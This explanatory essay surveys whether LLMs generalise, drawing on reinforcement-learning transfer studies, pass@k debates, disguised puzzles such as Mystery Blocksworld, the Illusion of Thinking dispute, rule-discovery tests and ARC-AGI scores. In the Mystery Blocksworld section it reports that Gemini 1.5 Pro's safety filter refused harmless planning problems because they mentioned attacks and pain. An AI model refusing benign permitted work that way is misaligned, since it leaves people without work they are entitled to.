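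Compositional generalisation means combining skills a model has practised separately. After learning to find common divisors of whole numbers and to solve polynomial equations, for example, a model should be able to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. Training improved the separate skills a lot, in one case by nearly 70 points, but didn't improve this combination at all. Most other combinations gained little, though the two that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points.

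Transformative generalisation means abandoning a practised method for a different one. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which a solver can do case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length *n* made from three letters, each available *n* − 1 times. Going through the cases is now impractical, but without the limit on each letter there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout exceed it, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. After training, accuracy on problems of this kind stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 percentage points.

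That loss is less surprising because training on a thousand problems that all reward one tactic tends to entrench it, and nothing in this training rewarded looking for another. OMEGA provides strong evidence that what models learn from narrow practice doesn't carry over far, but much weaker evidence about practice on a broad mixture. It also doesn't test a new domain. The exploratory problems are new instances of a familiar task, and the rest are new problems in a known field.

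In the same study, the accuracy of leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fell towards zero on the hardest levels. Checking an answer could also introduce errors. In about 38% of wrong responses at the easiest level, the chain of thought showed that the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Models can now solve much harder problems, as GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture shows.

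Small open-weight models are thus an imperfect guide to frontier models. The arithmetic of a training step is the same at any size, so if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every GRPO score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. But the percentages reported here may not hold for frontier models, because these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and often trained them on a single field, while frontier developers can train much larger models on many fields at once. Size alone may not improve transfer. Within the model families in Breaking Barriers, larger models gained more in trained fields than in untrained ones on average, although the two coding models described above showed the opposite pattern.

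### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have tested what reinforcement learning adds by letting models try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 2%, this chance is 2% with one attempt and 99.4% with 256.

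Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but fewer when both get enough attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics for 450 steps. On test problems from the same collection, the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. With many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions easier to find and added no new ones, which is known as the "sharpening" view. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

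A model given many attempts is also more likely to reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of them. But their Aimeville example casts some doubt on this check, because the solution they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel, the final answer of 73 is right, and pass@*k* counts the problem as solved.

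Work from 2026 often finds that the curves cross in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but cut its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that the losses are on problems the base model solves only through repeated sampling. But a model can solve new problems even as its total falls. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after standard training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%.

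Training doesn't always reduce the share of problems a model can solve in many tries. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B on school word problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still favour the view that training sharpens abilities the model already has, partly because simple detectors attached to its internal activations became no better at spotting planted mistakes during training.

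Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the decline that is compatible with models gaining new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's output on a few common solutions and make it less likely to produce rare ones that other problems need. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training beyond the fifth pass through the data raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

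They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems because it compares each answer's reward with those of its group, and here they are all the same. This procedure instead gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so eight failures still push the model away from the kinds of answers it has been giving. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, the method only roughly matched the base model.

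Worked solutions can help a model past the same obstacle. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, resumed reinforcement learning, and ran the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a model needs very little help to get past its limit, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find new methods unaided, because the worked solutions may have supplied them.

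Part of the dispute is only about what counts as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates how errors compound over the steps of a solution. At 80% accuracy per step, a model completes a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 attempts, and 256 attempts give it a 3% chance. At 95% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time on the first try. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but a problem that was out of reach is now fairly easy.

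Reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, even if the base model could already take every step involved. There is much less evidence that it can add a kind of step the base model never takes. Whether it can may matter little in a known field, where pretraining has supplied most of the steps, but could matter a great deal in a new domain.

### Coverage or transfer

The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks frontier models seem general because developers add data field by field. A model that does well in law, chemistry and accounting may have been prepared separately for each. Developers can also prepare a model for a single benchmark, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles. If Ng is right, a model's success across ten subjects is mainly evidence of how thorough its developer was.

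Coverage explains some of the evidence well. The gains in Breaking Barriers mostly stayed in or near the trained field, and the passages that influenced answers to slope questions were about slopes. But coverage alone can't explain why Qwen3-14B-Base got much better at programming after reinforcement learning only on mathematics, or why training on Cao and colleagues' abstract symbols improved performance on ordinary language. The evidence better fits a mixed account, in which pretraining covers the content of many fields and reinforcement learning in one of them teaches habits that help wherever the model already has the content and the main difficulty is reasoning.

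A developer could test whether reasoning habits transfer to a new field by leaving one, such as law, out of reinforcement learning and varying the number of other fields from, say, two to twenty. Scores in law should rise with the number of fields if habits transfer, and stay flat if training helps only in the fields it covers. The developer would need to mark the starting model leniently and give it a few sample answers, since otherwise gains from learning the answer format could be mistaken for gains in reasoning. Breaking Barriers ran a smaller version with one trained field at a time, so it can't show the effect of variety.

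Influence functions could provide a second test, if researchers extended them to reinforcement learning. When a model answers a legal question, the most influential training material might be legal texts, or it might include mathematics problems where checking was rewarded. The computation required is a serious obstacle. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample.

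Outsiders can't run either test on a closed model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. But they can write problems whose rules were invented after training ended. The developer can't have trained the model on those rules, though it may have trained the model on other invented ones.

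## Disguised and invented problems

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still take a task the model does well, change features such as the numbers, the names, or the convention of counting in tens, and see whether the score falls. The reasoning that solves the task stays the same, so the score should hardly move if the model has learned a general method, but should fall if it has learned only the usual cases. In a stricter kind of test, researchers make up the rules themselves.

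A lower score on a changed problem means little if the change made the problem harder, and critics have raised that objection against most of these tests. The best-known results date from 2023 to 2025 and come from models that developers have since replaced. They are worth knowing mainly because so much of the sceptical case rested on them.

### Addition in base 9

Addition in base 9 uses the method children learn at school, except that a carry comes at nine instead of ten, because the only digits are 0 to 8. To add 27 and 62, a person adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine, which is written as 10, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the same digits would give 89.

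Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models 11 tasks in a normal and an altered form, including two-digit addition. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it could give the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time. Its accuracy also depended on how common a base is. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

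| Base | Accuracy with no examples (%) | Accuracy with 16 worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Sixteen worked sums in the prompt closed most of the gap. GPT-4 could evidently carry out the procedure in an unfamiliar base, but often didn't without examples, which looks more like an unreliable ability than a missing one. But the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, so Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the rest of the gap.

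Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped places, where guessing would give 50%. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Models that did better on the normal tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model, a milder conclusion than their title suggests.

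Wu and colleagues also listed ways in which their results could be misleading. Some altered tasks may be harder for anyone. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may have to recall the tune in its usual key first and then shift it. On the other hand, the training text certainly contains some base 9 arithmetic, so scores might fall further under completely new conditions. They hypothesized that people would also make mistakes in base 9 when rushed but would get it right with enough time. The 2023 models had little time to think by today's standards.

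### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. New instances of a familiar task are the mildest kind of novelty, but 21 of the 25 models still scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Some of the originals had probably leaked into the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

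Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it revealing that a model's score varied between sets of versions, by more than 12 percentage points for the small model Gemma2-9B. But chance alone could produce that much variation. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18, so the spread is evidence only that the model makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average score.

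Their most striking test added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for the worst affected and significantly for o1-preview. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark helped some a great deal and others hardly at all.

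This is better evidence of shallow reasoning than the changed numbers are, because the models went wrong even though the arithmetic stayed the same. It doesn't quite establish Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so the habit of using every number nearly always works. A model with that habit may have misjudged what the question was about and then done the logic correctly.

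### One block problem, told twice

Blocksworld is the standard test of this kind for planning. The solver can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose red, orange and yellow blocks stand on a table, and a blue block sits on the orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The solver must move the blue block to the table and then stack the orange block on the blue one, which takes four actions.

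Researchers at Arizona State University wrote a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The red, blue, orange and yellow blocks become objects a, b, c and d, and unrelated English words replace the rest of the vocabulary. An object with nothing on top of it has "province", one on the table has "planet", and one in the hand has "pain". An empty hand is "harmony". If object b is on top of object c, it "craves" object c.

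The prompt states all the rules in these words. For example, the solver may "feast" b from c only if b craves c, b has province and there is harmony. Afterwards b has pain and c has province, and the three conditions no longer hold. The goal is for c to crave b.

| Step | Plain | Disguised | What the disguised step makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | b has pain; c has province |
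| 2 | Put blue on the table | Succumb b | b has province and planet; harmony |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | c has pain |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | c craves b; c has province; harmony |

A solver can find the disguised plan by working backwards from the goal, without thinking of blocks. Only "overcome" makes c crave b, and it requires c to have pain and b to have province. Only "attack" can give c pain here, and it requires c to have province, which c lacks at the start. Feasting b from c gives c province, but it also gives b pain and removes the harmony that "attack" also needs. Succumbing b then removes b's pain and restores harmony.

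*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Before reasoning models, the best score on the plain version was 62.6%, by LLaMA 3.1 405B. (The 57.6% that eggsyntax's posts give as the previous best was the highest score with a worked example in the prompt.) No earlier model passed 4.3% on the disguised version. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained what every disguised word meant. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers on this version because its safety filter flagged mentions of attacks and pain as potentially dangerous.

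Then o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that the disguise might have been in the training data, so they also replaced the words with random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006". The model solved 37.3% of those, while earlier models had scored zero.

A fairly small loss of accuracy at each step could cause the gap between 97.8% and 52.8%. If the steps of an eight-step plan succeed independently, a 97.8% success rate means about 99.7% accuracy per step, and 52.8% means about 92%. The disguise may have made o1-preview's reasoning less reliable without changing its method.

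### Was the disguise fair?

In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax objected that the disguise made the problems unnecessarily hard for a language model because it conflicted with English usage. "Pain object" is an odd way to state a fact, and nobody "feasts" one object from another. The version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. Eggsyntax wanted someone to repeat the test with a disguise that follows English usage, since that is what a language model has learned most deeply.

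The objection is reasonable, but o1-preview's results give it only limited support. If misleading English were the main problem, random strings should have been easier, since they have no meaning. The model did worse on them, although that version also laid out the prompt differently. GPT-4's failure even when given the key is harder to blame on the wording, because the key specified exactly how to turn the problem back into one about blocks.

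Valmeekam and colleagues were impressed by o1-preview but thought its planning far from robust. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger plain problems that needed at least 20 steps each. They also made 100 plain problems impossible by adding a goal that conflicted with the others. The model correctly called 27 of these impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. In one case it counted a block as "on" another because the first was somewhere higher in the same stack.

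They argued that tests should now also count cost, speed and guarantees of correctness. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a valid plan, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. A hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview and under $2 with GPT-4. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, eggsyntax complained of goalpost-moving. eggsyntax conceded that the extra computing made the comparison with earlier models uneven, but argued that it had little bearing on whether LLMs can reason at all, and that companies will gladly pay for answers to hard research questions. Cost and guarantees matter to someone choosing software for a warehouse, but they are weak evidence about whether LLMs can reason.

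### Newer models under disguise

The newest results come from a harder test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Their blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the older test, and some need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. They have since added models from 2026 to the paper.

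| Solver | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a classical planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 competition and had 30 minutes for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the plain tasks and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. Gemini still wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens. But it solved 231 of them, which it could not have done if it depended on the ordinary meanings of the words.

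Recognising the disguised domains, which might have let Gemini recall known strategies, can't be the main reason it coped with the disguise. Its chain of thought shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including blocksworld, from their structure alone. On those four, it solved 97 tasks in disguise and 104 in plain form. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved 134 of those tasks in disguise and 141 in plain form, the same drop of seven.

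These results largely undercut the original argument from disguised blocksworld, at least for the best models. They are weaker evidence about new domains. All eight domains come from a public competition, so their rules may well have been in the training data, and developers may have trained their models on similar planning problems. The prompt also states every rule. A model that passes has carefully followed those rules over many steps without help from familiar words, which is part of general reasoning, but it hasn't had to discover how anything works.

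The vocabulary still matters for weaker models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 blocksworld problems and replaced the names of actions and conditions with meaningless tokens, a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, solved 27 problems (67.5%) with the normal words, 19 (47.5%) with half of them replaced and 16 (40%) with all of them replaced. It attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from badly formed or illegal actions. Forty problems are too few to show the shape of the decline. The problems were short, which probably explains why Qwen did so much better here than other models of its time did on Mystery Blocksworld.

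### The Illusion of Thinking

A low score can also come from a mistake in the test. One of eggsyntax's three original examples of LLM failure was NATURAL PLAN, a 2024 benchmark in which models plan trips and schedule meetings. A commenter quickly pointed out that the paper was full of errors, and eggsyntax advised readers to be sceptical of it. Mistakes also contributed to a much more widely discussed dispute the following year.

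In June 2025, six Apple researchers, four of whom had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, reported that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
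- **Checker Jumping**: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**: ferry actors and their agents over a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks, much as in blocksworld.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without a long chain of thought. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail with eight (255 moves).

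Two other findings attracted more attention than the collapse itself. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their token allowance was unused. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping also didn't help, although following a procedure should be easier than inventing one.

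The number of moves also didn't predict failure. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it failed after about four valid moves with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had rarely been trained on them. If so, the models were relying on Chollet's bank of stored programs, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

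### Replies to Apple

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had measured the models' ability to write out long answers more than their ability to reason. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. At roughly ten tokens a move, listing the solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. In some outputs from another user's replication, the model wrote that it had seen the pattern and was stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

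Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues marked every model wrong for not finding one. In Blocks World, the prompt called for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one. The checker accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instruction could waste effort looking for the shortest.

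The reply's first version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make them run out of tokens at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that they don't. After the correction, they would run out at about 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models underestimate how much they can write and stop too soon. That would explain the falling effort, but stopping early shouldn't cause illegal moves like Claude's.

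The impossible puzzles don't explain the River Crossing results either, since Claude had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists. The 15-disk program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a stock exercise in programming courses and a model could produce the code from memory. But the program does make it less surprising that supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help the models in Apple's tests. If they already knew the algorithm, their difficulty was carrying out hundreds of steps by hand without a mistake. People are bad at that too, and a person with a computer would write the program.

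Later models can carry out much longer sequences. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, frontier models wrote several valid plans of over 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a set of lifts. That is more than the 1,023 moves needed for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, and a single illegal action would have made the plan invalid. The puzzles differ from those in Apple's test, and a step that is easy in one domain may be hard in another. Still, these results make it hard to argue that reasoning models have a fixed ceiling at a few hundred steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned more on disguised tasks, which is evidence against the idea that effort always drops when a problem gets hard.

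### Guessing the rule

In all of these tests, the prompt gives the model the rules, whereas a scientist has to work them out. In 1960 Peter Wason, who also devised the card task, told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and let them test other lists to find it. Many suspected "numbers going up by two" and tried lists such as 8, 10, 12, which fit. The actual rule was that the numbers increase. To discover this, a person has to try a list that should fail if their guess is right, such as 1, 5, 90, and find that it fits. About 20% of Wason's subjects solved it.

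*Numberwang* (2025), a pilot experiment by eggsyntax and collaborators, gave LLMs the same kind of problem. The team wrote 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and picked ten of varying difficulty. The easiest was Wason's rule. Others required the list to have a prime number of elements, the list to contain an odd number of odd numbers, or each element to be the first non-zero digit of the previous one divided by 17. Eleven models each saw three lists that fit the rule. They could then propose five lists at a time, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which ones fit before giving a final answer.

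Most of the models did badly, with four finding none of the rules and five finding only one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) found four. Overall, the models succeeded in 12 of 110 attempts, or 11%. Claude 3.6 Sonnet also graded the final answers, including its own, and was instructed to be lenient.

In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output wasn't in the format the software required. Apart from that, the main failure was confirmation bias. The prompt told the models repeatedly to try to disprove their guesses, but they kept proposing lists that fit those guesses. When a result contradicted a guess, some models added a special case instead of dropping the guess. Success sometimes depended on whether the first batch of guesses happened to include one close to the truth.

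Confirmation bias is a more interesting failure than an arithmetic error, because choosing a good experiment is a large part of research. Wason found the same bias in people, so it can't by itself distinguish LLMs from general reasoners. The comparison with his 20% is loose, since his subjects were given a misleading example and had to find only the easiest rule. The experimenters found every rule in two to eleven turns when they played four informal rounds against each other, but they had designed the game.

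The pilot was small, with one attempt per model and rule. Its designers chose not to use examples or scaffolding to improve the models' performance, partly because they didn't want to advance a capability they considered dangerous. Some of the rules are also surely in the training data. The models did better than expected on a variant of the hailstone sequence, a famous puzzle in which the next number depends on whether the last was odd or even, and the designers suspected this was because the sequence was familiar.

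### Worlds made to order

To rule out familiarity, the same group planned a larger experiment in worlds that a program would generate at random. A world might contain eight objects called zorples. Each zorple has a number called its zibblosity and may or may not be quizzleplistic, and a scientist can splorficate it or wuzzle it. The program also sets hidden laws, such as that splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity. The model chooses the experiments, an automatic lab assistant reports the results, and at the end the model must predict new results or write down the laws.

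The design has several advantages over lists of numbers. No training text describes these laws, several causes can interact, and the experimenters can make a world as simple or complicated as they like. The words also obey English grammar, so eggsyntax's complaint about Mystery Blocksworld doesn't apply. Any world simple enough to test will contain some familiar pieces, such as doubling, so a sceptic could still say that only the zorples are new. But Chollet himself asked that a system combine old pieces into a new program.

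A related test, *Auto-Bench* (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025), appeared a month after the pilot. It hides a network of causes that models must find by experiment. In one version, the model picks a person in an invented social network, which raises the scores of that person and all their friends by one. GPT-4o worked out the whole network every time with three or five people, but in 30% of trials with ten. In a version about chemical reactions, where influence runs in only one direction, its success rate fell from 100% with three molecules to 15% with ten.

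The social version has a simple solution. Choosing each person once shows who all their friends are, so nine experiments are enough for ten people, and the models had 20. A model that could solve the problem for five people had little left to learn about the method. GPT-4o most likely lost track of the results, since the same study found that models failed more often to trace changes of state as the record grew longer. A written table or a few lines of code would help with that, and GPT-4o predates reasoning models, so these failures reveal less about discovery than the headline scores suggest.

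In December 2025, eggsyntax reported that LLMs could work out the laws of invented worlds like the one with the zorples, up to some level of complexity, though not very reliably. The full write-up had not yet been published, and without it nobody else can judge how complicated the worlds were or how the models went wrong. The result contradicts the view that LLMs can only handle systems they have read about. It doesn't show how quickly their success rate falls as the number of laws grows, which matters more for research. The ARC-AGI-3 games pose a similar challenge, and scores on them are public.

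## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

The best-known tests of whether a system can discover rules are the three versions of ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. François Chollet published the first in 2019 with his paper on measuring intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, develops the tests and runs a yearly competition. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions. People disagree about how much the software around the models contributed to these scores, and about whether developers had prepared the models for this kind of puzzle.

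### From grids to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is the first one changed according to a rule. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be to fill hollow shapes with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as counting, movement and symmetry. Two people who tried the private test scored 97% and 98%.

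ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but is harder. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the test's designers removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each of the rest. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30 in the first version. Every puzzle was solved by at least two untrained testers.

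In March 2026, small video games replaced the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between turns. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to send a move, but not how to win, what the controls do or what anything on the screen is.

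*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives the example of FT09, a public game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ. A player has to infer this rule from the screen and from what happens after each move.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed enough from each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Most of the work in each game is finding out the rules, so each one is a small new domain, unlike disguised blocksworld.

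### How people set the baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level, which is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

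The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in *a* actions gets

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap of 115%. (The paper's printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.) If people take 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

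The game score is an average that gives later levels more weight: level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first two of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, which earns it 25% for that level, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 25%. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

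Low scores are hard to interpret under this formula. A model that finished every level of every game using twice as many actions as humans would also score 25%, even though it had worked out all the rules. On the official leaderboard, a model must stop after using five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a model that explores slowly often scores zero on that level.

### Scores since 2024

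The table gives scores in per cent, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* gives some model families a single line each, so the first two figures for each of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are for the whole family. The two ARC-AGI-3 columns come from different harnesses and aren't comparable. ARC Prize introduced the second harness, the provider adapter, in September 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
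|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 18 | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7 | – | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3 | – | – |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5 | – |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
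| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Ten releases from three companies have scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which is probably as high as that test goes.

For years, scores on ARC-AGI-1 were good evidence for Chollet's side of the argument about scale. In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet wrote that they had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained on the test's public puzzles, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called the increase surprising and important.

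ARC-AGI was also one of eggsyntax's three examples of LLM failure in June 2024, but it stopped being a valid example six months later. On eggsyntax's question about scale, larger pretraining runs had barely helped, while training models to write long chains of thought helped enormously. So Chollet was right that pretraining alone would not be enough, but the solution was to add another stage of training to the same kind of model. This is a much smaller change than the fundamental breakthrough that, if needed, would lengthen timelines.

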